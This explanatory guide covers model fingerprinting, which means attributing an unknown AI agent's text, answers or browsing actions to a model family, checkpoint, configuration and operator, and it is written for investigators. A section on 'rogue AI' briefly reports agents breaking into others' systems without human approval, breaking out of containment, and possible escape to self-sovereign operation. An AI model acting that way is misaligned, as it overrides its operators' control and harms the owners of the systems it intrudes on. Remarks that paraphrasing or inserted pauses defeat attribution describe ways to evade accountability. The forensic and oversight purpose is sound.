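# What a model fingerprint match can and cannot show about who is running an AI system

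## Models, configurations and operators

Model fingerprinting is a group of techniques for identifying which AI model produced a piece of text or a pattern of actions. Every language model's output has measurable regularities, such as frequent use of certain phrases or an uneven spread of answers to requests for a random number. A fingerprint is a set of these regularities that helps distinguish one model from another. Researchers have developed the techniques mainly to catch people who copy models without permission and to check that a paid service runs the model it advertises.

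Model fingerprints also interest anyone who has to explain what an unknown AI agent did. An investigator typically has some text the agent wrote and some logs of its activity, and wants to know who is responsible. A fingerprint is evidence of which model the agent was running on, which is a narrower question. The difference is easy to underestimate, and the simplest way to see it is to follow one model from the file its makers published to a server where somebody runs it.

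### From a public file to a rented server

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into probabilities for the next piece of text. Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen line, has about 27 billion weights. One user's copy of the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, consists of 15 weight files and a few small files, including a licence, a template for laying out conversations and some default settings. Qwen's official page on the site gives the few lines of code that load the model by name.

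A checkpoint is one exact set of trained weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), a study of how customers can verify which model is answering them, uses the word this way and reserves "family" for a group of checkpoints that share ancestry. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, is a checkpoint in the Qwen family. It is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. A hosted model is one that outsiders can use only by sending text to a provider's service and getting text back, while the weights stay with the provider.

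Product names are a poor guide to the model, configuration or operator behind a system. Bruckner probed 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, and noted that its catalogue often lists the same weights under several names. The tests could not distinguish the answers of one flagship product with a proprietary brand from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

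Suppose a woman downloads Qwen3.6-27B to build an agent. She writes a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any other input. She chooses sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. She may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization), or fine-tune the model by training it further on her own examples. Strictly speaking, a fine-tuned copy is a new checkpoint, but nobody else can look it up, so it makes more sense to count it among her choices than among Alibaba's.

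These choices can change behaviour a good deal. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on telling such variants apart, cites earlier work in which raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 shifted benchmark scores by as much as 10%. It also discusses "abliterated" models, whose weights somebody has edited to disable refusals.

So far she has a program that takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent she needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the most basic loop, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats. As an example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites a sentence from Anthropic's documentation that describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

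The term "harness" is new and has no settled definition. Some writers say "agent framework" instead. Others use "scaffold" for what the developer prepares before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* finds that this distinction does not hold in practice. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes operational settings in the harness as well as software. For an investigator, the exact boundary of the harness matters less than the whole configuration, which consists of the checkpoint, system prompt, sampling settings, precision, fine-tuning and harness.

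Finally, she rents a server, copies the files onto it and starts the agent. That running copy, on those particular machines or accounts, is a deployment, and she is its operator because she controls it. A cloud company owns the hardware, Alibaba made the weights, and a stranger may have written the harness, but none of them started this agent.

If the model were hosted, the harness would run on her side and the model on the provider's, with an account linking the two. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) describes both set-ups as common among services built on language models. Resellers and aggregators can also sit between the operator and the provider, so tracing a line of text back to an operator may involve several companies.

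### How far down a match can reach

When somebody reports that an unknown agent "is Qwen", the statement could sit at any of five levels. Each needs evidence of its own.

| Level | In the example | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Qwen | Output closer to samples from Qwen models than to samples from other lines |
| Checkpoint | Qwen3.6-27B | Differences between this model's output and that of its near relatives |
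| Configuration | That checkpoint with her prompt, settings and harness | Traces of the prompt, tools or settings, compared with reference runs |
| Deployment | The copy on her rented server | Network addresses, server logs, account identifiers |
| Operator | The woman herself | Rental, payment and login records, and proof of who was using the account |

Text can help identify the model family, checkpoint and configuration, since all of them concern what software was running, but it does not help identify the deployment. If two unrelated operators run the same configuration on separate servers, their agents' answers come from very nearly the same probability distribution, and collecting more answers will not reveal which operator is running which agent.

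The same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different systems, because computers round their numbers, different chips and programs round in a different order, and the errors add up over billions of operations. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked one Qwen checkpoint whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. It gave "yes" a probability of about 38% on one combination of software and graphics chip and 56% on another, enough to flip the answer. Their method uses such deviations to infer what type of chip and serving software lies behind a chat window. An investigator might learn that the server has an Nvidia H100, but not whose H100 it is.

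### A model match is class evidence

Forensic examiners have the same difficulty with shoes. OSAC's *Standard for the Articulation of Footwear and Tire Interpretations* (2024), a proposed standard from a US body that drafts rules for forensic laboratories, separates two kinds of feature. Class characteristics are the design and physical size of the sole, which a shoe shares with every other shoe of that make and size. Distinguishing characteristics set one shoe apart from others of its class. They include manufacturing defects, unusual wear, and random damage such as cuts, scratches and tears (OSAC lexicon, *Randomly Acquired Characteristic*). The two kinds are usually called class evidence and individual evidence.

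The standard limits what an examiner may conclude from each. Suppose a print at a crime scene agrees with a suspect's shoe only in design and size. The examiner may report that the print supports that shoe over a different one, but must add that any other shoe with the same class characteristics and general wear is also a possible source. A cut in the same place and at the same angle narrows the pool of possible sources, but not to a single shoe. Even in its strongest category, the standard describes the pool as "exceedingly small" and forbids claims of certainty. It also forbids the word "match", which is common in the literature on model fingerprinting.

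A model match is class evidence, like the make and size of a shoe. Finding that an agent runs on Qwen3.6-27B is consistent with a suspect who runs that model on a rented server, and with everyone else who runs the same files. The match is still evidence for a suspect who uses that model over one who doesn't, and it is stronger when fewer other people use it. A mismatch can help rule out a suspect, but less reliably than a mismatched shoe print, because an unfamiliar system prompt can make a known model look like an unknown one.

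In one respect, a model investigator has less to work with than the comparison with shoes suggests. Two pairs of shoes from the same factory start to differ as soon as their owners walk in them, and individual evidence consists of those differences. Copying a weight file reproduces it exactly, and ordinary use leaves it unchanged. Anything distinctive has to come from what the operator adds, such as an odd instruction in the system prompt or a home-made tool, and other people can copy those files too.

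If only one company holds a model's weights, as with a hosted model or a private fine-tune, a fingerprint match identifies that company. This inference depends on a fact from outside the text, that nobody else has a copy. If the weights were stolen or leaked, someone else could produce the same output. Even when the inference holds, the match identifies only the company that runs the model. Any of a popular hosted model's many customers could have given the agent its instructions.

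### Fingerprints, watermarks and a crowded vocabulary

Fingerprints arise without anyone planning them. For example, Qwen's preference for a particular number when a user asks for a random one came from its training, and nobody at Alibaba chose it. A watermark is a signal that somebody adds on purpose so that a detector can find it later. Li and colleagues make this distinction between a model's intrinsic characteristics and marks that developers embed deliberately.

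Developers often add a watermark by altering the step at which the model picks its next word. Anyone who runs open weights on a private server controls that step and can leave the watermark out. A fingerprint is harder to remove because it is not a separate part that an operator could switch off.

Not every paper follows this usage. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) says that people often conflate fingerprinting with watermarking, but it also presents a method for "injected" fingerprints, in which the owner modifies the model so that a secret phrase triggers a set reply. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides fingerprints into intrinsic and "invasive" ones. An invasive fingerprint is a planted mark, closer to a watermark than to the regularities an investigator would look for in an unknown agent's text.

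Readers can also mistake what a paper is trying to identify. Most fingerprinting research serves copyright owners, who need to recognize a stolen model even when it has a new system prompt. Researchers therefore design these methods to ignore differences in prompt, temperature and quantization. Richardeau and colleagues instead try to distinguish configurations of the same model, which they call "instance-level fingerprinting", because a regulator who has audited a model needs to know whether the version now in service behaves as the audited one did. They built 237 "instances" from 25 open-weight models, mostly by varying the temperature and the system prompt.

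An instance in that sense is a combination of weights, prompt and settings. Two people who use the same combination are running one instance, even though there are two deployments and two operators. A headline result about "identifying the instance" is therefore not evidence that anyone can find a particular running copy, let alone the person operating it. Wimbauer and colleagues use "fingerprinting" differently, to mean identifying the serving software and hardware, and their method assumes that the attacker already knows the model and its system prompt.

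### What would count as a rogue AI

When people ask who is responsible for an AI system, they now sometimes worry that the answer is nobody. A rogue AI instance, in the narrow sense an investigator needs, is a running AI system that no person or organisation controls.

News coverage uses "rogue" far more loosely, for almost any agent that does something its makers did not intend. Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* objects that the word implies agents were beyond the control of the companies that built them, when those companies had failed to specify limits. That is a fair complaint about the loose sense. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) more carefully distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, Sourbut considered the first two to have already happened and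 the other two to be hypothetical. The narrow definition is closest to full escape.

Whether an AI system has an operator depends on what counts as control. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. People may be able to stop a system even when they are not directing it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face acted without any human's approval, yet their weights never left OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have cut the power. If control means only the ability to stop a system, these agents still had an operator. The essay contrasts them with "self-sovereign" agents, which would have no human owner, pay for their own computing and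 move between providers.

An investigator who suspects a rogue AI after a fingerprint match thus still has two questions to answer. One is who is operating the model, since many people use the same weights. Answering it requires records that tie the activity to a machine, an account and eventually a person.

The other gap, between an operator and a rogue AI, is harder to close because calling an AI rogue means claiming that it has no operator. The agent's own statement that it is independent is weak evidence, since an operator can write a system prompt telling it to say so. A failed search for an operator doesn't prove much either, because people who use agents to commit crimes have good reason to hide, and the records can look the same whether an operator is well hidden or doesn't exist.

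## Matching text or actions to a known model

To match an unknown agent to a model, an investigator compares the agent's output with output from a list of known models and finds the closest match. The comparison can use ordinary text, answers to questions the investigator picks, or actions such as clicks and tool calls. Published accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to above 99%, and much of that variation depends on how closely the samples from known models resemble the agent's output.

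### The procedure

The investigator first saves the agent's output exactly as it arrived, and then works only on copies. Line breaks, formatting marks, punctuation and timestamps all matter. Pasting text into a word processor can turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, and some matching methods rely on such details. The sample should contain only the model's own output, without web pages the agent quoted or stock phrases the harness inserted.

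The next step is to list the candidate models. Most methods assign a sample to whichever candidate fits best, so if the true source is missing from the list, they attribute the sample to another model. When Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) left xAI's Grok out of the candidates in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. The list should therefore be long, include recent releases and close relatives of the most likely models, and name each set of weights only once.

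The investigator then collects reference outputs from every candidate model, under conditions as close as possible to those that produced the sample. If the agent wrote customer-service emails, the references should be customer-service emails of about the same length. The investigator can run an open-weight model from its published files. For a hosted model, the safest source is the company that made it, since a reseller may be serving something else under the same name. The investigator should hold back some of the reference outputs from the comparison to measure later how often the method errs.

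Feature extraction turns each output into numbers, such as how often a word appears, what share of answers were "42", or how long the agent paused between clicks. Scoring compares the sample's numbers with each candidate's and produces either a probability for each candidate or a distance from it, depending on the method.

A useful report gives the candidate list, the conditions under which the references were produced, the runners-up's scores and the method's error rate on held-out outputs. It also gives the level of the match, such as model family or checkpoint. "Closest to Qwen3.6-27B among 40 candidates, with another Qwen checkpoint almost as close" supports a conclusion about the family but only a weak one about the checkpoint. Reporting only that "the agent is Qwen" omits this distinction.

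The features an investigator can use depend mostly on whether the agent still responds. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), a study of how AI systems recommend products, divides fingerprinting into active methods, which choose their own inputs, and passive methods, which use whatever text exists. If an agent broke into a server last month and no longer responds, the investigator has only the traces it left and must use passive methods. If it still replies to messages, the investigator can ask it questions that known models answer differently, and can ask again when the result is unclear. But the questions may alert the operator, who can switch the agent off or change its model.

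The kind of trace an agent leaves also matters. An agent that sends emails leaves plenty of prose. One that moves through a network may leave thousands of commands but little prose, so its actions may be all there is to compare.

### Text the agent left behind

The simplest text classifiers count features of a response. One might count every word and every pair of neighbouring words, giving extra weight to those that are rare across the whole collection of responses. Another might count short runs of characters, which capture word endings, punctuation and the spaces around a dash. The classifier trains on thousands of responses, each labelled with the model that wrote it. For each candidate model, it learns a weight for every feature, positive if the feature makes that model more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Given a new text, it multiplies the counts by the weights, adds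 up the results for each candidate and converts the totals into probabilities.

Sun and colleagues built one classifier of this kind from words and word pairs, and another from a text embedding model, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers reflecting its content and style. They added a final layer to the network with one output per candidate and trained it to identify which model wrote a response: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 responses from each model for training and 1,000 for testing, all to the same set of prompts. The embedding classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 85.5% for the classifier based on words and word pairs and 20% for random guessing.

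To find out what carried the signal, Sun and colleagues damaged the texts in different ways and retrained the classifier each time:

| What remained of the text | Accuracy among the five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, such as headings, bold text and bullet points | 73.1% |
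| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice evidently provides most of the information that identifies a model, and word order adds little. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When every word was replaced by a placeholder, the pattern of headings and lists still identified the model in nearly three cases out of four, which is a good reason to preserve formatting.

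These texts were answers to ordinary chat requests, and all five models came from different companies. Models from the same family are much harder to tell apart. The same approach was 59.8% accurate among four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% by chance, and 63.1% accurate between the 14-billion and 32-billion versions alone, against 50% by chance. A short passage may therefore give decent evidence of a model's family but hardly any of the specific checkpoint. Longer passages help, but accuracy levelled off beyond about 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 200 words.

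An investigator can now try to match a text to a model without training a classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading AI models one text at a time and asked which model wrote it, without providing a candidate list or writing samples. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The best detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, identified the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Its output also includes reasons, unlike a trained classifier's. For example, the detectors associated GPT's news articles with a missing comma before "and" in lists, and Gemini's stories with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks.

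For the other eight companies, Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by new models (those released in 2026). The three strongest detectors also made consistent errors. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude, and most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT.

Desai and colleagues link these errors to distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A detector that doesn't recognise a new model might also default to a well-known one, and they think this explains most of the other open-weight texts misattributed to Claude. But in texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the detectors identified traits particular to Claude, such as its dry wit, far more often than in texts from the same two companies' earlier models.

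An earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that training can transfer a style in this way. They fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model (a model not yet trained as an assistant), one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. Text style seems to follow the training data at least as much as the base model's weights.

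This kind of error can badly mislead an investigator trying to find out who runs an agent. A match to Claude points to a hosted model, and therefore to a company with customer accounts. If the text came from Kimi K3, anyone with enough hardware could have produced it, and the investigator would be asking the wrong company for records. When text matches a hosted model, investigators should always compare it directly with the output of open-weight models that may have learned from that model.

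Classifiers also go out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the method of Sun and colleagues to train a classifier on text from one old version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The classifier identified the correct family for 99.6% of new texts from those versions, but for only 72.0% of texts from three later versions of each. When the subject matter changed too, accuracy fell to 65.3%.

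Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, adapts a separate copy of a language model to predict each family's text. It then runs an unknown text through every copy and picks the family whose copy predicts it best. The method limits how much any one token can contribute, so that a few odd words don't decide the result. ATLAS reached 84.3% accuracy on later model versions and 74.3% when the subject changed as well. This is a clear improvement, but in the second test it still assigned about one text in four to the wrong family, out of five. Fresh references from current models remain the better option whenever the investigator can get them.

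Rewriting the text can weaken the evidence further. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), paraphrasing cut the accuracy of a word-based classifier from 98.7% to 53.1%. Sun and colleagues' classifier still reached 91.4% on paraphrased text, but they had trained it on paraphrased examples. To do the same, an investigator has to guess that somebody rewrote the text and, ideally, how they did it.

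### Questions the investigator chooses

If the agent still answers, an investigator can ask which model it runs on, but the answer is weak evidence. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave its maker as Google's DeepMind. Models pick up such answers from their training data, and an operator can also dictate one in the system prompt.

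LLMmap, an early tool for active fingerprinting, asks less direct questions and looks for patterns in the replies. A good question makes the average distance between answers large for two different models, but small for the same model under different system prompts or sampling settings. "What's the size of your training set?" is good at separating different models because they usually give a made-up figure, which tends to differ from model to model.

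The tool sends questions, pairs each with its reply and passes the set to a trained network that identifies the model. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues also found that questions that work poorly alone could help in combination, because some of them distinguish only a few particular models. They designed the tool to handle unknown system prompts and applications that feed retrieved documents to the model, and an investigator is likely to encounter both.

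Bruckner's July 2026 study uses much shorter answers and many more of them. It relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. A tester can learn a good deal about a model from the distribution of many such answers, but almost nothing from one.

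The method starts with ten prompts that a model can answer in one word, including prompts for a random city, a favourite colour and a coin flip. Each is written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 versions. Bruckner sent each version to a model 30 times, or 15 times for expensive models, as separate requests with a fixed system prompt and a temperature of 1. After the answers are cleaned, for example by treating different spellings of a colour as the same answer, each version gives a table of how often each answer came up. The 40 tables together are the model's fingerprint. Collecting fingerprints for 165 models took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

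To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their tables for the same request. For two distributions P and Q, the formula is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / M(x))

The sum runs over every possible answer x, and an answer with zero probability in P adds nothing. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

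Take the woman from the earlier example, who runs an agent on Qwen3.6-27B. Suppose the agent sends messages to a company's support desk, and an investigator there gets it to name a random number in 50 separate conversations. The investigator puts the same request to two candidate models. All the figures here are invented:

| Answer | Unknown agent | Qwen3.6-27B | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
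| 42 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 47 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 73 | 20% | 40% | 0% |

For the agent and Qwen, the average distribution M gives 42 a probability of 70% and 73 a probability of 30%. The agent's divergence from M is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3), or about 0.037. Qwen's is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3), or about 0.033. The distance is the average of the two divergences, 0.035.

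For the agent and the other candidate, M gives 50% to 42, 40% to 47 and 10% to 73. The two divergences are about 0.742 and 0.536, and the distance is 0.64. On this one request, the agent is far closer to Qwen. The investigator would repeat the calculation for the remaining requests and average the distances.

Bruckner's real distances fall in a similar range. On a single request, two halves of the same model's answers typically differed by 0.075, and halves from different models by 0.489. Averaging over all 40 requests gave 0.140 for the same model and 0.463 for different ones. The same-model distance isn't zero because 15 answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution.

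An investigator checking a claim such as "this agent runs on Qwen3.6-27B" has to set a threshold for how small a distance counts as a match. A stricter threshold accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true claims rejected equals the share of false claims accepted. Bruckner ran 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons of different models, and found an equal error rate of 7.3%. At that threshold, the test would wrongly reject about 12 of the 165 true claims and wrongly accept nearly 2,000 of the false ones. The rate was 10.6% with only eight of the 40 requests and 23.3% with a single request.

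A test with a 7.3% false-acceptance rate is good enough for a customer checking one advertised model, but it is less useful for searching through many. An investigator who compares an unknown agent with 164 wrong models should expect about 12 of them to pass. Falling below the threshold is therefore weak evidence for a candidate found by trying every model on a list. The gap between the nearest candidate and the next few matters more.

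The distances also give some evidence of ancestry. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour among the other models. This matched the documented family for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the study, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. Results varied a lot between families. The method identified 83% of the GLM models and assigned no other models to that family. It identified 73% of the Qwen models, but half of the models it assigned to Qwen were documented as belonging to other families, so a report that an agent is "closest to Qwen" deserves particular caution.

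Some of those apparent mistakes may reflect real but unadvertised relationships between models. The tests could not distinguish Qwen from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own flagship model. Palmyra X5's distance from the open-weight Qwen3-235B was 0.141, almost exactly the usual distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no accusation, but it shows why an investigator should not assume that a model sold under a proprietary brand has private weights.

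A model can also fail to match the one it was built from. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3 and says so in its documentation, yet the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. Heavy further training had apparently overwritten the original preferences.

A model's fingerprint also varies between providers. For 31 models served by more than one company, the typical distance between two providers' copies was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for a single copy. Ten of the 34 pairs were as far apart as some pairs of different models. Quantization, updated weights or other changes to the service could explain these differences. An investigator's copy of a model may therefore have a noticeably different fingerprint from the suspect's copy, even if both started from the same files.

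A bigger problem with applying the method to somebody else's agent is that its operator chooses the settings. Bruckner controlled the system prompt and temperature, switched off step-by-step reasoning, and excluded models whose reasoning could not be switched off. An unknown agent may also remember earlier questions or refuse to cooperate. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau and colleagues use sequences of two symbols to distinguish configurations by the traces their settings leave, but those traces interfere with a test meant to identify only the model.

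A method from November 2026 needs far fewer exchanges. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues asked models to write 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single response, choosing each by instinct. Their classifier uses how often a model writes each number and the order of the numbers, including the size of the jumps between them and how soon they repeat. It identified the right model among 51 recent ones 92.72% of the time from one response and 97.12% from four. With four responses, it only confused models from the same developer.

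The method looks promising for investigations because one long answer is much easier to get from an uncooperative agent than a thousand short ones. But accuracy drops sharply when the answer is cut short, to about 50% with only the first 32 numbers. Meng and colleagues also assumed that the true model was one of the 51, and they did not separately control system prompts, reasoning modes or sampling settings. Their results therefore don't show how well the method would work if an operator used an unusual system prompt.

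### Clicks, pauses and tool calls

Agents leave a different kind of trace when they use websites. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same web-browsing harness, Midscene.js, and had them answer questions with Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon. A tracking script on each page recorded every click, scroll, key press and change of page, with times in milliseconds. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average pause between events, how far down the page the agent scrolled and what share of its clicks landed on links. They then trained a classifier to identify the model from these numbers, without using any text the model had written or any information about the network connection.

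The classifier's F1 score combines the share of a model's sessions that it recognised with the share of its attributions to that model that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The headline result of 0.96 was for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.97 on another set. Averaged over all 14 models, the scores were between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

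Timing was the strongest clue. When Lugoloobi and colleagues inserted random pauses between actions, the classifier's scores dropped sharply. Retraining it on sessions with similar pauses recovered most of the loss, because the classifier could still use where the agents clicked and which keys they pressed. Scores also rose with the amount of activity recorded, averaging 0.27 after ten events and 0.72 after a hundred, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions.

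The results depend heavily on the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six of the models and a second harness, Browser Use, which gives a model the page's code as well as a picture of the page. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness scored about 0.80 to 0.83. Those trained on one harness and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where chance was 0.17. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.81.

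Changing the task lowered scores nearly as much. Across all 14 models, a classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 0.41 to 0.50 on the other set, and one trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon. In the most striking case, the classifier recognised Qwen3.5-27B almost perfectly when training and test questions came from the same set, but almost never when they came from different sets, with scores of 0.02 or less.

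Serving software had a smaller effect. In a test with three models, a classifier trained on sessions from one serving program scored about 0.83 to 0.84 on sessions from the other. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary the type of graphics chip or the server location, either of which could alter the pauses.

To use these methods, an investigator must run every candidate model in the same harness as the agent, on the same site, with similar tasks. This is feasible if the agent used a popular open-source harness and the logs reveal which one, but the investigator would not have a private harness written by the operator. Once the candidate sessions are recorded, training a new classifier takes only seconds. The site's owner must also have had a tracking script in place before the agent arrived, because an ordinary server log shows which pages a visitor requested but not where on the page the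 visitor clicked.

Tool choice may be a steadier signal than timing. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offered models several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one each model picked. They ran 20 such situations 50 times each, for 1,000 requests, and shuffled the order of the tools every time. To compare two models, they calculated each model's share of choices for each tool and added up the squared differences. They then shuffled the model labels on the choices 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference was larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, they concluded that the models differed.

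AgentProv separated all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models. Its main advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues added hidden system prompts. They gave five models three different prompts each and compared each result with the same model without a prompt. The weights never changed, so any reported difference was a false alarm. AgentProv gave one false alarm in 15 trials, while two tests that compare text gave ten and eight. The researchers' adapted version of LLMmap gave three. Fifteen trials on small models are not many, but the gap between one and ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

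Tool choice may also reveal which base model a fine-tuned model was built on. Hermes developers applied similar chat training to three base models, two from the Llama line and one from Mistral. In their choice of tools, the resulting models were closer to their own bases than to one another. Other kinds of training can still change tool choice. A Qwen3 model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as they were from each other.

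AgentProv checks a claim about a model's identity rather than searching a list for the best match. An investigator would therefore use it after text or one-word answers had suggested a candidate. Wang and colleagues assume that the tester chooses which tools the model sees. Customers of a hosted service normally do, but in most agents the operator chooses them. An outside investigator could try AgentProv only if the agent accepts new tools from the sites it visits, or if the investigator has gained access to the service that runs the model.

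## Checking how far a match can be trusted

Comparing an agent's output with a list of known models always produces a nearest candidate, even if no model on the list produced the output. Before anyone acts on the match, a second person should look for ways it could be wrong. The method may have confused two closely related models. The true source may be missing from the list, or it may be a modified copy of a listed model. The threshold for accepting a match may have worked only on the cases the investigator used to set it. Some of these errors are visible in the scores, but the investigator can find others only by testing the method on output from a known source.

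### Close relatives

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes as the candidate models become more alike and as editing removes clues from the text. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained a classifier to identify the source from layout, grammar, word choice and text embeddings combined. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

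| Text the classifier received | Accuracy among eight families |
|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 81.4% |
| Without the opening and closing words | 76.1% |
| Also without headings, lists and other formatting | 71.9% |
| Also without capitals, punctuation and symbols | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased by another model, otherwise intact | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, with all the same cues removed | 55.9% |

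On untouched text, the classifier chose the wrong family almost one time in five. When the text had been paraphrased and stripped of surface cues, the classifier was wrong more than two times in five. That is still far better than chance, so a match on edited text is some evidence, but it isn't enough to support a conclusion by itself. With only 50 words of this edited text, accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%, depending on which part of the response the words came from.

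The kind of writing matters at least as much. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, it identified the source of 95.3% of responses that argued a case or gave advice, but only 35.9% of those that rewrote a supplied passage, probably because rewriting leaves a model little choice of content or structure. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of the rewriting tasks and GPT-4.1 in 12.5%, which is no better than guessing. Language also affects accuracy. A classifier trained on English answers and tested on Persian ones was right 34.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one trained and tested on Persian. An average error rate can therefore greatly understate the chance that a particular match is wrong. A reviewer should ask for the error rate for the named model, on the kind of task the agent was doing and in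 the language it was using.

Accuracy drops further within a single family. Modarres and colleagues compared four Llama models in six pairs, and the classifier chose the right model between 61.4% and 72.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The hardest pair was the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. After paraphrasing and stripping, no Llama pair reached 60%. Accuracy in other families varied a lot. The classifier separated two releases of Mistral Small 94.4% of the time, but the 8-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen3 only 62.3%.

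*DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sends a model 20 prompts, four times each, and compares the spread of its answers with stored answers from known models. In tests on 86 live hosted services, this method picked the exact service for 448 of 516 samples. In 63 of the 68 errors, it picked another model from the right family, so it got the family right 99% of the time.

The usual sign of this kind of confusion is a second-best match from the same model family with almost the same score. Another sign is that the best match changes when the investigator splits the sample in half and repeats the comparison on each half.

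Collecting more responses makes a match more reliable, but by less than it would if the classifier's errors were independent. Suppose a classifier has a 61.4% chance of picking the right one of two models from a single response. With independent errors, a majority vote over 25 responses would be right about 88% of the time, and a vote over 101 responses about 99%. But one agent's responses share a system prompt and settings, which can shift them all in the same direction. In one of Hu and colleagues' measurements, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint slightly further than the average distance between two models of the same family. A classifier could therefore attribute a hundred responses produced under an unfamiliar setting to the same wrong model in that family.

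Two models with a shared origin can still be easy to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on three pairs, each made up of a "teacher" model and a "student" distilled from it. Accuracy was 74.6% for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, whose student had evidently developed a very distinct fingerprint. The classifier had samples from both models in each pair, so these results don't show which model it would have picked if the student had been missing from the list.

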